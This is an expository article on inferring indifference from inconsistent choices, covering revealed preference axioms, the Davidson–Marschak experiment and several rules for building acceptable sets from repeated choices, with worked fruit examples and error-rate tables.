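# Recovering indifference from inconsistent choices: the Davidson–Marschak problem and the methods that address it

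## Preference, indifference and what choices show

In economics, revealed preference theory infers what people prefer from what they choose. Paul Samuelson introduced the approach in 1938, hoping to define preferences through choices alone, without reference to mental states. Economists have largely not gone that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), but they still infer preferences from choices. Border (2012), in *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice*, states the rule for this inference: a person who takes x when y was available either prefers x to y or is indifferent between them.

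The rule is hard to apply to people who choose differently on different days. In *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (1959), the philosopher Donald Davidson and the economist Jacob Marschak pointed out that a person does not always make the same choice from the same options, even when the circumstances seem the same in all relevant respects. Most economic theory ignored this. The best-known theories of decision derived a person's utilities from a fixed pattern of preference and indifference, which inconsistent choices do not provide. A person who chooses inconsistently may have made a mistake, had a change of mind, or liked the options equally well. Davidson and Marschak warned that an analyst who always chose the last explanation would find indifference nearly everywhere.

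### Rankings with and without ties

A *menu* is the set of options that a person faces in one decision. An apple (a), a banana (b) and a bowl of cherries (c) can form four menus with at least two options: {a, b}, {a, c}, {b, c} and {a, b, c}.

Preference, in this literature, always compares two things. Three symbols cover the comparisons:

- a ≻ b: the person strictly prefers the apple to the banana.
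- a ∼ b: the person is *indifferent*, or in other words ranks the two as equally good. This is a *tie*.
- a ≽ b: the apple is at least as good as the banana, so that either a ≻ b or a ∼ b holds.

We can define both strict preference and indifference from ≽. If a ≽ b and b ≽ a both hold, the person is indifferent between a and b. If only a ≽ b holds, the person strictly prefers a to b.

A ranking is *complete* if it compares every pair of options, and *transitive* if a ≽ b and b ≽ c imply a ≽ c. A *strict order* is a complete and transitive ranking without ties, such as a ≻ b ≻ c. A *weak order* is a complete and transitive ranking that allows ties, such as a ∼ b ≻ c, where the apple and the banana share first place. Three options have six strict orders and thirteen weak orders: the same six, six more in which exactly two options tie, and one in which all three tie.

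Completeness rules out having no feeling about how two options compare, a state that is easy to confuse with indifference. In Border's example, someone choosing between a holiday in Cork and one in Ayr is in this state, which differs from feeling that the two are equally good.

Ties can also fail to be transitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard counterexample, a row of 1,000 cups of coffee in which the first has no sugar and each later cup has one grain more than the cup before it. Nobody can taste a single grain, so a drinker is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups. If ties were transitive, the drinker would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but the drinker is not. A weak order is therefore an idealization even for a careful chooser. This matters less when the options are few and plainly different, as the three fruits are.

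### Acceptable sets and the weak axiom

Someone with the ranking a ∼ b ≻ c has two best fruits in the menu {a, b, c}. The *acceptable set* of a menu contains the options that a person is taken to regard as best there, so in this case it is {a, b}. Economists write the acceptable set of a menu A as C(A), and call the rule that assigns an acceptable set to every menu a *choice correspondence*. *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) quotes the economist David Kreps, who explains the notation with the example of a consumer who would be happy with either x or y. The acceptable set then contains both, even though the consumer will end up with one.

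An ordering fixes the acceptable set of every menu. For the two rankings used so far the sets are these:

| Menu | Acceptable set if a ≻ b ≻ c | Acceptable set if a ∼ b ≻ c |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | {a} | {a, b} |
| {a, c} | {a} | {a} |
| {b, c} | {b} | {b} |
| {a, b, c} | {a} | {a, b} |

Going the other way, from acceptable sets to an ordering, takes some test of whether the sets fit together. The usual one is the *weak axiom of revealed preference*. In words: if x is acceptable in one menu where y is available, then in any other menu that contains both, y cannot be acceptable unless x is acceptable too. In symbols, for any menus A and B that both contain x and y:

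if x ∈ C(A) and y ∈ C(B), then x ∈ C(B).

Suppose that a person's acceptable set is {a} in the menu {a, b, c} and {b} in the menu {a, b}. The apple is acceptable in the larger menu, where the banana is also available, and the banana is acceptable in the smaller menu. The axiom therefore requires the apple to be acceptable in the smaller menu too, but it is not. No ordering could produce these sets, because the apple would have to rank strictly above the banana to give the first set and strictly below it to give the second.

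Ties allow a subtler violation. Suppose the acceptable set is {a, b} in the menu {a, b} but only {a} in the menu {a, b, c}. The person treats the apple and the banana as equals when they are the only options but rejects the banana when cherries are added, although the cherries have no bearing on how the apple and the banana compare.

Violating the axiom can be reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a visitor who would rather stay at a friend's house for tea than go home, but who leaves in a hurry when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The visitor now prefers going home to having tea because they have learned something about the friend from the offer. The axiom assumes that each option means the same thing to the person on every menu, and an experimenter has to make sure that it does.

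Border shows that when the acceptable sets are known for every menu of two and of three options, and none is empty, the weak axiom holds exactly when some weak order generates all the sets. With fewer menus, the axiom can hold even when no weak order generates the sets. The standard example is a *cycle*, in which a person takes a over b, b over c, and c over a in three different menus. If those are the only menus in the record, each pair of options occurs together only once, so the record cannot violate the axiom. Yet no strict order can produce these choices, since a ≻ b and b ≻ c would imply a ≻ c. Adding the menu {a, b, c} produces a violation, at least if the option taken from each pair was the only acceptable one, because any option the person finds acceptable among the three was rejected for another in one of the pairs.

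A *reversal* is a simpler kind of inconsistency, in which someone chooses differently from the same menu on different occasions, such as the apple from {a, b} on Monday and the banana on Tuesday. A choice correspondence has only one entry for each menu, so an analyst must either treat one of the choices as a mistake or enter {a, b}.

### Why one choice cannot show a tie

Someone choosing from the menu {a, b} may take a because they strictly prefer it (a ≻ b), or because they are indifferent (a ∼ b) and must take one of the two. An observer who sees them take a can conclude only that they do not strictly prefer b. Danan (2006), in *Revealed preference and indifferent selection*, calls a choice made under indifference an indifferent selection, and separates what a person would pick from what the person likes at least as much, two relations that economists often treat as one. The two can differ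 even if nobody ever picks an option they like less, because a person who likes two options equally may pick either.

Acceptable sets, which the weak axiom is about, therefore cannot be observed directly. Balakrishnan, Ok and Ortoleva (2021), in *Inferential Choice Theory*, criticize the way economists usually teach the subject on this point. Each time a person chooses from a menu, the observer learns one member of the acceptable set, not the whole set. Many textbooks ignore this problem or assume that every acceptable set has a single member. That assumption rules out every ordering that allows a tie for best, and with it the standard model of the consumer.

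Treating the one observed pick as the whole set of acceptable options can also make a consistent person look inconsistent. Suppose again that the ranking is a ∼ b ≻ c. The person takes the apple from {a, b, c} and later takes the banana from {a, b}. Both picks are best in their menus. But an analyst who records {a} for the first menu and {b} for the second will find the violation of the weak axiom described earlier and report a failure of rationality, even though the person is simply indifferent between the two fruits. Bouacida examines the requirement to choose a single option as one possible explanation for the failures of the axiom in experiments.

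People can be asked for more than a single pick. Border mentions letting them strike out the options they reject and counting whatever remains as chosen. This works in a laboratory, but shoppers and voters leave no such record. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage suggested another method, later made precise by Danan, which adds a small sum of money to the option the person did not take. Someone who is indifferent should switch for any bonus, however small, while someone with a strict preference should not switch if the bonus is small enough. Danan proves that preferences can be recovered along these lines, provided that they change smoothly as the options change and that there is always a slightly better option close by. However, the proof assumes knowledge of choices at arbitrarily small differences, and an experiment can only test bonuses down to some smallest amount. If a bonus of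 one penny switches the choice, the person may be indifferent or may have had a preference worth less than a penny.

The more common remedy is to show the same menu again. An indifferent person may take the apple once and the banana another time, so a reversal suggests indifference but does not prove it. Border imagines a diner who has the burrito on Monday, the pasta on Tuesday and the sushi on Wednesday, and asks whether these are three choices from one menu or a single choice of a varied week of meals. Repetition can also miss indifference, because an indifferent person who happens to take the apple every time leaves the same record as someone who strictly prefers it.

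### Trees or a playground

The difference between a tie and a slight preference can matter to other people, even though an indifferent person by definition does not mind which option they get. Gerasimou illustrates this with a community that must decide between planting trees and building a playground. Of three residents, Anna strictly prefers the trees, while Basel and Cora are indifferent. If everyone's real preferences were known, the decision would be easy, because choosing the trees would make Anna better off and nobody worse off.

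Now suppose each resident names one project and the majority decides. Anna names the trees, while Basel and Cora may each name either project, so there are four possible combinations of votes. In three of them, the trees get at least two votes. In the fourth, Basel and Cora both name the playground, and it wins by two votes to one. That result is worse for Anna than the trees and better for nobody. Economists call such an outcome *Pareto inefficient*, meaning that an available alternative would make at least one person better off without making anyone else worse off. If Basel and Cora each tossed a fair coin to decide, this would happen one time in four.

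The vote goes wrong because it counts two arbitrary picks as preferences. If Basel and Cora had been able to name both projects, only Anna would have recorded a preference between the two, and the trees would have won.

The problem also arises without majority rule. Danan describes a planner who will change the status quo only if the change harms nobody. One person strictly prefers the change. The other is indifferent but happens to choose the status quo when asked. The planner mistakes this for a conflict of interests and keeps the status quo, even though the change would have helped one person and harmed nobody.

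Inferring indifference too readily is no safer than never inferring it. Suppose that Basel and Cora mildly prefer the playground, but an analyst attributes their choices to indifference. Anna's wish then decides the matter against the majority's preference.

### The analyst's task

The analyst starts with a list of menus and the option a person chose each time. Usually, some menus are repeated and some choices conflict. In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) aim to recover the ordering, possibly with ties, that best matches each participant's choices.

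Suppose a person chooses among an apple (a), a banana (b) and cherries (c). Offered {a, b} twice, the person takes the apple once and the banana once. The person also takes the apple from {a, c}, the banana from {b, c}, and the banana from {a, b, c}. No strict order fits all five choices, because the two choices from {a, b} conflict. The closest is b ≻ a ≻ c, which fits all but the apple taken from {a, b}. The weak order a ∼ b ≻ c fits all five, since every option taken is among the best in its menu. The ordering in which all three fruits tie also fits all five, but it would fit any other choices equally well, including cherries every time they were offered. The analyst has to find the ordering, including any ties, that best describes the choices, and needs a definition of "best" that doesn't favor an ordering merely because it is compatible with any choices.

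## Why indifference can explain any set of choices

Davidson and Marschak began by listing five ways to reconcile a theory of fixed preferences with people's inconsistent choices. One is to treat the theory as a standard for how people ought to choose, and every departure from it as an error. Another is to argue that the options only looked the same. For example, winning a dollar now and winning a dollar in ten minutes may be different prizes, so a person could treat them differently without being inconsistent. No set of choices could refute either defence, because any inconsistent choice can be called an error, and any two choices can be said to involve different options.

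The analyst can also read inconsistency as indifference. Someone who takes a over b and soon afterwards takes b over a then counts as indifferent between the two, and someone who chooses in a cycle counts as indifferent between all the options in it. Davidson and Marschak warned against this reading, but they did not spell out why it would make indifference "all-pervasive".

The two remaining approaches replace fixed preferences with probabilities. Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee, who tested expected utility theory in 1951, counted a person as indifferent between two options if the person chose each half the time, but they did not change the theory's axioms. Davidson and Marschak wanted to put the probabilities into the axioms.

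### Total indifference fits everything

Call one choice from one menu an *observation*. Under the *permissive standard*, an ordering fits an observation if the chosen option is among the best in its menu. So if the person took x from the menu A, the ordering fits when

x ≽ y for every y in A.

*Total indifference* is the weak order in which all options tie, so x ≽ y holds for every x and y. Whatever a person chooses from a menu, total indifference ranks that option at least as high as everything else on the menu, so it fits any set of choices. The analyst cannot dismiss it as an irrational ranking, because it compares every pair of options and is transitive, since x ≽ z is always true.

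The proof makes no use of what the person chose, which is exactly why the fit is worthless as evidence. Suppose that a person chooses once from each of the four fruit menus, {a, b}, {a, c}, {b, c} and {a, b, c}. There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible records, and orderings differ greatly in how many of them they fit:

| Ordering | Records that fit, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| a ≻ b ≻ c | 1 |
| a ≻ b ∼ c | 2 |
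| a ∼ b ≻ c | 4 |
| a ∼ b ∼ c | 24 |

Suppose the person's choices agree perfectly with a ≻ b ≻ c. All four orderings in the table fit these choices perfectly. An analyst who goes by fit alone has no reason to prefer the strict order, even though it allows only one of the 24 possible sets of choices and the person made exactly that set.

Merging two neighbouring ranks in a weak order, so that a ≻ b ≻ c becomes a ∼ b ≻ c, preserves every comparison of the form x ≽ y and adds new ones. Every observation that fitted the old ordering therefore fits the new one. Each merge can improve the permissive fit or leave it unchanged, but cannot worsen it, and repeated merging ends in total indifference.

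People working on the problem do not regard total indifference as a useful answer. In *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, an online essay on repairing inconsistent preferences with as few changes as possible, niplav remarks in passing that replacing them with indifference over all options would make little sense. The essay's method avoids this by accepting only strict orders as repairs, which rules out real ties as well as spurious ones.

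### Adding only the ties that the choices require

A more careful analyst might start with no ties and add only the unavoidable ones. The procedure has four steps.

1. Whenever the person took x from a menu that contained y, record that x is at least as good as y.
2. Apply transitivity. If x is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, record that x is at least as good as z. Continue until nothing new appears.
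3. Wherever the list now has both "x is at least as good as y" and "y is at least as good as x", treat x and y as tied.
4. Put the resulting groups of tied options in a strict order that agrees with the list. If the list does not rank two groups, either may come first.

Any ordering that fits every observation under the permissive standard must contain all the ties from the third step, because they follow from the choices by transitivity. No other ties are necessary, because the comparisons between any two groups all run in the same direction. The procedure therefore finds a perfectly fitting ordering with as few ties as possible.

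It works well on the five fruit choices from the end of the previous section. The reversal in {a, b} makes the apple and the banana at least as good as each other. Both are at least as good as the cherries, but the cherries are not at least as good as either of them, because the person never took the cherries. The result is a ∼ b ≻ c.

The trouble starts with cycles. Suppose there are five options, and the person chooses once from each of the ten pairs. Nine choices agree with the order a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d ≻ e. In the tenth, the person takes e over a. The list now contains a chain that returns to its starting point:

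a ≽ b ≽ c ≽ d ≽ e ≽ a.

This chain is a loop, so the analyst can follow it from any option to any other. Each option is therefore at least as good as every other, and all five tie, even though nine of the ten choices agreed on a complete ranking.

The number of options that an exceptional choice ties together depends on which pair it comes from. If the person had instead taken b over a and made the other nine choices as before, there would be no cycle, and the strict order b ≻ a ≻ c ≻ d ≻ e would fit all ten. Taking c over a would tie a, b and c, but leave d and e ranked below them. Taking d over a would tie four options. Taking e over a is the worst case, because it ties all five. It is also the choice that most looks like a slip, since the option that looks worst by the other nine choices beats the one that looks best.

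To see how often such a collapse can happen, suppose that a person flips a fair coin for every pair. All the options tie when a chain of choices leads from each option to every other. Mathematicians call a complete set of pairwise results a *tournament*, and a tournament with this property *strongly connected*. *Number of strongly connected labeled tournaments on n nodes*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, lists how many there are. Dividing that number by 2^(n(n−1)/2), the number of possible records, all equally likely under coin flips, gives the probability that all n options tie. For comparison, the last column gives the share of records that fit some strict order.

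| Options | Pairs | Possible records | Records in which all options tie | Share | Share that fit a strict order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 38% | 38% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 544 | 53% | 12% |
| 6 | 15 | 32,768 | 22,320 | 68% | 2% |
| 7 | 21 | 2,097,152 | 1,677,488 | 80% | 0.2% |

The encyclopedia credits the recurrence behind the counts to the mathematician E. M. Wright. F(n) is the number of possible records for n options, and S(n) is the number in which all n tie. Every record has a single top group, whose members tie with one another and beat everything else. If the top group has s members, there are C(n, s) ways to choose them from the n options, S(s) ways for them to tie, and F(n − s) possible records among the remaining options. Multiplying these three numbers gives the number of records with a top group of size s, and summing over s gives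 F(n). With three options, the top group has one member in 3 × 1 × 2 = 6 of the 8 records. It can never have exactly two members, because a single choice between two options can't form a cycle. The other 2 records are the two cycles, one in each direction.

Total indifference may be the right conclusion about someone who chooses by flipping coins, since an indifferent person could well choose that way. But the analyst reaches the same conclusion about the person with nine orderly choices out of ten, and so cannot tell the two apart.

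Collecting more choices makes this worse. A new observation can add a comparison to the list but never remove one, so ties accumulate. Suppose a person strictly prefers a to b but slips and takes b one time in twenty. Over twenty showings of that pair, the chance of at least one slip is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, and a single slip is enough to tie the two options. If slips are possible in every pair, then with enough repetition every pair will show a reversal. The analyst will then conclude that a person who takes the preferred option 95% of the time is indifferent among all the options. Davidson and Marschak's warning is right in the sense that the method of inference produces ties whether or not the person is indifferent.

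### The shopper with a constant utility function

Economists who study consumers met the same problem when they asked whether a *utility function*, which assigns a number to every bundle of goods, could explain purchases made at known prices. The function explains them if the bundle the consumer bought always has at least as high a number as any other bundle the consumer could have afforded. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that a constant function, which represents total indifference by giving every bundle the same number, passes this test for any purchases.

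A shopper buys two apples for £4 in a week when apples cost £2 each and loaves of bread cost £1 each. The next week the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys two loaves for £4. Each week the other bundle would have cost £2. A constant utility function fits these choices, even though they look perverse.

Economists exclude that function by assuming that the consumer always wants something more. Under the usual version of this assumption, *local non-satiation*, every bundle has a better one as close to it as you like. *Empirical Welfare Economics* (2021) describes it as the most common way of giving utilities enough structure to be tested against data. In the first week, two loaves would have left the shopper with £2 to spare, so some bundle very close to the two loaves was both better and affordable. The shopper chose the two apples over that bundle, so the apples must be strictly better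 than the loaves. By the same reasoning, the second week makes the loaves strictly better than the apples. Both can't be true, so no consumer who always wants more could have made both purchases.

A purchase shows that the bundle bought is strictly better than any alternative that cost less, because choosing the alternative would have left money over. If the alternative cost the same, the purchase shows only that the bundle bought is at least as good. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a set of purchases fits some locally non-satiated preference exactly when no chain of these comparisons that returns to its starting bundle includes a strict preference. Economists call this condition the *generalized axiom of revealed preference*. Whenever it holds, a continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function also fits the purchases, so assuming these properties does not restrict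 the purchases any further. Hal Varian gave another proof in 1982.

The remedy works only if the consumer can buy goods in small amounts. Dziewulski and colleagues describe a case in which goods come only in whole units. Suppose that a shopper with £3 buys a pear for £3 when a peach costs £2, and on another day, again with £3, buys a peach for £3 when a pear costs £2. Each time the shopper passes up a cheaper alternative, so the two purchases violate the axiom. Yet a shopper who prefers more fruit to less, and does not mind which kind, could have made both. On either day £3 buys only one piece of fruit, and the £1 saved by choosing the cheaper one buys nothing more, so this shopper is indifferent between the pear and the peach.

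When someone chooses among an apple, a banana and a bowl of cherries, there are no prices and no slightly larger apple on the menu, so the choice shows only that the chosen option is at least as good as the others, not that it is strictly preferred. Experiments with lotteries can partly address this. If one lottery gives at least as good a chance as another of reaching every level of prize, and a better chance of reaching some, the analyst can assume that people strictly prefer it. That rules out total indifference, but it settles only the pairs in which one lottery has this advantage. For the other pairs, the analyst has to measure fit in a way that keeps indifference from explaining every choice.

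### Asking an ordering to match the whole acceptable set

Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024) accept in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, an earlier version of their lottery study, that indifference may well become all-pervasive if the analyst is careless about which ties to infer. Their own procedure uses a stricter test, the *exact standard*, under which an ordering fits a menu only if its best options there are exactly the acceptable ones. As before, every acceptable option must be among the best, but now every option among the best must also be acceptable. If an ordering ties two options as best in a menu, the data must therefore show that both are acceptable there.

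A person who sees each pair of three options once might choose in a cycle, taking a from {a, b}, b from {b, c} and c from {a, c}. From these single choices, the acceptable sets appear to be {a}, {b} and {c}. If the person were indifferent among all three options, the acceptable sets would be {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}.

| Ordering | Menus missed, permissive standard | Menus missed, exact standard |
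|---|---|---|
| a ≻ b ≻ c | 1 | 1 |
| a ∼ b ≻ c | 1 | 2 |
| a ∼ b ∼ c | 0 | 3 |

The change of standard reverses the ranking in the last column. Total indifference goes from the best of the three orderings to the worst because it is wrong about every menu, while the strict order misses only {a, c}. In the example with five options, a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d ≻ e misses one pair out of ten, and total indifference misses all ten, including the nine orderly choices.

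The economist Marcel Richter worked out in 1966 which acceptable sets some weak order can reproduce exactly. Dziewulski and colleagues set out his condition, the *congruence axiom*, with two relations. Write x R y if x is acceptable in some menu that contains y, and x P y if, in addition, y is not acceptable in that menu. The axiom forbids any chain

x₁ R x₂ R … R xₖ with xₖ P x₁.

Richter proved that some weak order fits all the acceptable sets if and only if there is no such chain. The weak axiom of revealed preference forbids only the shortest of these chains, those involving two options, so it can allow a cycle spread over three menus that the congruence axiom rules out. Under the permissive standard, a chain that closes on itself simply produces a tie, but under the exact standard it is a contradiction if any step is strict.

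The exact standard stops cycles from turning into ties, but reversals can still do so. To record a reversal, an analyst usually puts both chosen options into the menu's acceptable set, a step known as *merging*. Someone who took a once and b once from {a, b} then has the acceptable set {a, b}, which a ∼ b fits exactly. Now suppose a person chooses twice from each pair of fruits and three times from {a, b, c}, and never takes the same option twice from the same menu. Merging then makes the whole of each menu acceptable, and total indifference fits all four menus exactly. This would be true even if some of the nine choices were slips, because the exact standard takes the acceptable sets as given and does not test the rule that built them.

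The exact standard can also penalize real ties too heavily. If a person sees every menu only once, every acceptable set has a single member, so any tie for best in a menu counts as a miss. In the fruit example, merging the five choices gives the acceptable sets {a, b} for the repeated menu, {a} for {a, c}, {b} for {b, c} and {b} for {a, b, c}. The ordering a ∼ b ≻ c, which fitted all five choices under the permissive standard, now misses {a, b, c}, because the person chose only the banana there. The strict order b ≻ a ≻ c also misses one menu, {a, b}. The exact standard therefore scores the two orderings equally, even though a single choice from {a, b, c} could never have matched a tie there.

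Dohmen and Gerasimou discuss a similar case. Someone accepts lotteries A1 and A2 when they are the only options and when a third is available, but accepts only A1 from a menu of four. Dohmen and Gerasimou count the failure to accept A2 from the menu of four as one mistake. It may be a mistake, or the person may be indifferent between A1 and A2 and happen never to have picked A2 from that menu. Participants saw each menu five times. An indifferent person who flips a coin between two options will pick the same one all five times with probability 1/16.

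### Indifference as a probability of one half

Davidson and Marschak instead assumed that a person choosing between a and b takes a with some probability P(a, b) and otherwise takes b, so a single reversal is little evidence of anything. The person *stochastically*, or probabilistically, prefers a if P(a, b) is above one half but below 1, and absolutely prefers a if it is 1. The person is indifferent if and only if P(a, b) is exactly one half.

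The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen had already described consumers by choice probabilities in 1936, to allow for cases where a person cannot tell at once which of two things is better. According to *Probabilising the consumer* (Lenfant, 2018), a history of these models, other economists almost never mentioned his proposal before 1950.

When choices are probabilistic, a person with a clear ranking can still choose in a cycle. Suppose someone chooses a over b 80% of the time, b over c 80% of the time, and a over c 90% of the time. The ranking is a, b, c. If the person chooses once from each pair, the choices will form a cycle with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.9, or 10%, even though the person isn't indifferent among the three options.

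Transitivity then needs a new definition, and Davidson and Marschak used two. Suppose that P(a, b) and P(b, c) are both at least one half. *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires P(a, c) to be at least one half as well. *Strong stochastic transitivity* requires it to be at least as large as the larger of the other two. The stronger condition comes from the idea that people choose more consistently between options that lie further apart in utility. Formally, Davidson and Marschak looked for a utility function u whose differences rank pairs of options in the same way as the choice probabilities do:

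u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d) exactly when P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d).

For three options, such a function exists exactly when strong stochastic transitivity holds. Absolute preferences do not fit. Everyone takes six cents over five and $50,000 over nothing, so both choices have probability 1, and the formula would assign both pairs the same difference in utility. Davidson and Marschak called that absurd and excluded such pairs by assumption, so the theory applied only to options close enough in value for a person to waver between them.

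They tested it on 17 students from an elementary logic class at Stanford. Each student made 319 choices between pairs of wagers on the roll of a die, over three sessions a few days apart. The die had one nonsense syllable on three faces and another on the other three, so the two results were equally likely. The stakes were small amounts of money, and the students played 107 of the wagers for real without knowing in advance which ones.

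The researchers never showed a student the same pair of wagers twice, because people in a pilot study had almost always repeated their earlier choice, and the researchers suspected that they remembered it. With only one choice per pair, the experiment could not estimate any choice probability, so it could not establish whether a student was indifferent between two wagers in the sense just defined. It could only test transitivity, by counting cycles. Each student faced 76 sets of three wagers and chose once from each of the three pairs in a set. Two of the eight possible patterns of choice are cycles, so someone choosing at random would average 19 cycles out of 76.

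The students averaged 7.88, or 10.4%, and none made more than 16. A second set of 76 tests, which used choices between wagers to compare differences in utility, averaged 8.12. If strong transitivity held and the probabilities were spread evenly over all the values it allows, the expected number would be 10.45. Davidson and Marschak accepted weak transitivity for all 17 students and strong transitivity for 15 of them in each set of tests. These individual results are uncertain, because the decision rule had a 24% chance of error for weak transitivity and 10% for strong, but the result for the group as a whole is much more reliable.

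Every student produced at least one cycle, so an analyst who read cycles as indifference would have found at least one three-way tie in every student's choices. Cycles were most common among wagers worth nearly the same. Where the average payoffs within each pair differed by half a cent or less, about 20% of the sets gave cycles, close to the 25% expected of someone indifferent between all three wagers. Among the other sets, about 9% did. Some of the cycles may well have come from ties or near-ties.

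But cycles also became rarer with practice. Across both sets of tests, their rate fell from 13.4% in the first session to 10.5% in the second and 7.4% in the third, although each session used different pairs of wagers in random order. Indifference alone would not obviously explain this decline, unless the students gradually settled on a fixed way of breaking ties. Davidson and Marschak suggested that the students had learned to choose transitively. If so, at least some of the early cycles were probably mistakes due to inexperience, and counting them as ties would have wrongly recorded them as indifference.

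Defining indifference as a probability of one half keeps it from applying too widely, but makes the definition too narrow. A person who chooses option a from a pair 51% of the time is not indifferent under this definition, yet no practical experiment could distinguish them from someone who is. The usual margin of error, two standard errors, shrinks to one percentage point only after about 10,000 choices from the same pair. An even split would not establish indifference either, since a probability of 0.51 can easily produce one, and an odd number of choices cannot split evenly.

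*The random thickness of indifference* (Duffy and Smith, 2024) describes the same difficulty in standard random utility models, in which a person's utilities vary by chance from one choice to the next. Two utilities in such a model are equal with probability zero, and the smallest change breaks a tie. Duffy and Smith call this a knife edge and say it makes indifference thin.

An analyst could widen the definition of indifference to include a range of choice probabilities, say from 0.45 to 0.55. Suppose a person chooses a over b 55% of the time, b over c 55% of the time, and a over c 60% of the time, which is consistent with strong stochastic transitivity. The first two pairs count as ties and the third as a strict preference. Like the drinker with the thousand cups of coffee, this person is indifferent between adjacent options but not between the first and last, so no weak order can represent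 all three comparisons.

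## Deciding when repeated choices show a tie

The exact standard compares an ordering with a person's acceptable sets, so an analyst with repeated choices must first build those sets from the choices. The simplest merging rule, which Dohmen and Gerasimou apply to their lottery data, counts an option as acceptable in a menu if the person chose it there at least once. Some experiments avoid this step by letting people select several options at once, as in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), but most record one choice at a time.

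Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022) formalize the simple rule in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*. They call a person's choice probabilities "induced by indifference" if there is a weak order for which, in every menu, the options the person chooses with positive probability are exactly the highest-ranked ones. At most one weak order can meet this condition, and choices from two-option menus determine it. If the person always chooses x from {x, y}, x ranks strictly above y. If the person sometimes chooses each, they tie.

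Ok and Tserenjigmid regard this as a first test. Choices due to indifference must pass it, but other choices can pass too. For example, the choices of someone who takes x over y 99% of the time pass, so x and y count as tied, although an occasional mistake or change of mood would explain the other 1% better.

### Two errors that pull in opposite directions

Suppose an indifferent person picks between two options by tossing a fair coin. After n showings, the chance that every toss has gone the same way, so that the person appears to have a strict preference, is

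2 × (1/2)^n.

Now take again the person who has a strict preference but slips 5% of the time. The chance that both options appear among the n choices, so that merging produces a false tie, is

1 − 0.95^n − 0.05^n.

| Showings | Indifferent person looks strict | Strict person looks indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 6.25% | 23% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 40% |

More repetition cures the first error and worsens the second, which brings back Davidson and Marschak's problem.

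The best number of showings under this rule depends on how common true ties are. If half of all pairs are ties, the analyst makes the fewest mistakes with five showings, but still misjudges about 14% of pairs. If only one pair in ten is a tie, the analyst does better to show each pair once and assume that there are no ties. That assumption is wrong for 10% of pairs, whereas merging two showings is wrong for nearly 14%.

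The errors also add up over an experiment. Five options make ten pairs, and showing each pair five times gives 50 choices. Someone with a strict order who slips 5% of the time has a 0.95^50, or about 8%, chance of making all 50 choices without a slip. Merging will therefore produce at least one false tie for about 92% of such people.

Assuming that an indifferent person is equally likely to choose either option also favors the method. Someone who is indifferent but takes the apple 80% of the time, perhaps out of habit, has a 33% chance of appearing to have a strict preference after five showings.

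### Larger menus hide ties

A tie between three options is harder to see than a tie between two, because all three have to turn up. Five choices from a menu of three can come in 3^5 = 243 sequences, of which 150 include every option. With four options, 240 of the 1,024 sequences do. If the person is indifferent among everything on the menu and picks at random, merging recovers the whole acceptable set this often:

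| Options in the menu, all tied | After 5 showings | After 10 showings | Showings needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 99.8% | 6 |
| 3 | 62% | 95% | 11 |
| 4 | 23% | 78% | 16 |

An experimenter who shows every menu the same number of times will therefore find ties in the pairs but miss them in the larger menus. If someone is indifferent among the apple, the banana and the cherries, and sees each of the four fruit menus five times, merging has only a 51% chance of giving the right acceptable set for all four. Otherwise, the person seems to violate the weak axiom or to have some strict preference, even though they never made a mistake.

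### Requiring more than one choice

An analyst can guard against slips by ignoring any option that the person chose only once. If an option must be chosen at least twice in five showings to count as acceptable, the rate of false ties at a 5% slip rate falls from 23% to 2.3%. But the analyst then detects only 62.5% of true ties. If a person choosing between tied options is equally likely to pick either one each time, 12 of the 32 possible sequences split four to one or five to nil. More showings can reduce both errors if the analyst also raises the threshold.

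| An option is acceptable if chosen at least | False ties (5% slips) | True ties found (fair coin) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 5 | 23% | 94% |
| 2 times in 5 | 2.3% | 62.5% |
| 1 time in 10 | 40% | 99.8% |
| 2 times in 10 | 8.6% | 98% |
| 3 times in 10 | 1.2% | 89% |
| 5 times in 20 | 0.3% | 99% |

Repetition causes trouble because the rule treats a single choice of each option as enough to show a tie. If the analyst instead requires each option to receive a fixed share of the choices, say a quarter, every extra repetition helps.

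But a fixed threshold works badly in larger menus. Three options cannot each be chosen twice in five showings, so the two-in-five rule can never detect a three-way tie. If the menu has five options and the person chooses each once, no option reaches the threshold and the acceptable set is empty.

### Fishburn's rule

In 1978 the mathematician Peter Fishburn compared each option with the one that the person chooses most often from the same menu. Martinetti, Montes and colleagues, in *On a Correspondence Between Probabilistic And Fuzzy Choice Functions*, describe one of his constructions, which divides an option's choice probability by the highest choice probability in the menu. The result is 1 for the most popular option and lower for the others. The analyst then sets a cut-off λ between 0 and 1. Write P(x, A) for the probability that the person chooses x from the menu A. The acceptable set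 is

C_λ(A) = {x in A : P(x, A) ≥ λ × the highest P(y, A) in the menu}.

If λ = 0, the analyst accepts every option chosen with positive probability, which is the simple merging rule. If λ = 1, the analyst accepts only the option or options chosen most often.

For example, suppose a person choosing from {a, b, c} takes the apple 50% of the time, the banana 30% and the cherries 20%. At λ = 0.3, an option is acceptable if it is chosen at least 15% of the time, so all three are acceptable. At λ = 0.5 the threshold is 25%, so only the apple and the banana are acceptable. At λ = 0.8 it is 40%, so only the apple is acceptable. The most popular option always qualifies, so the acceptable set is never empty.

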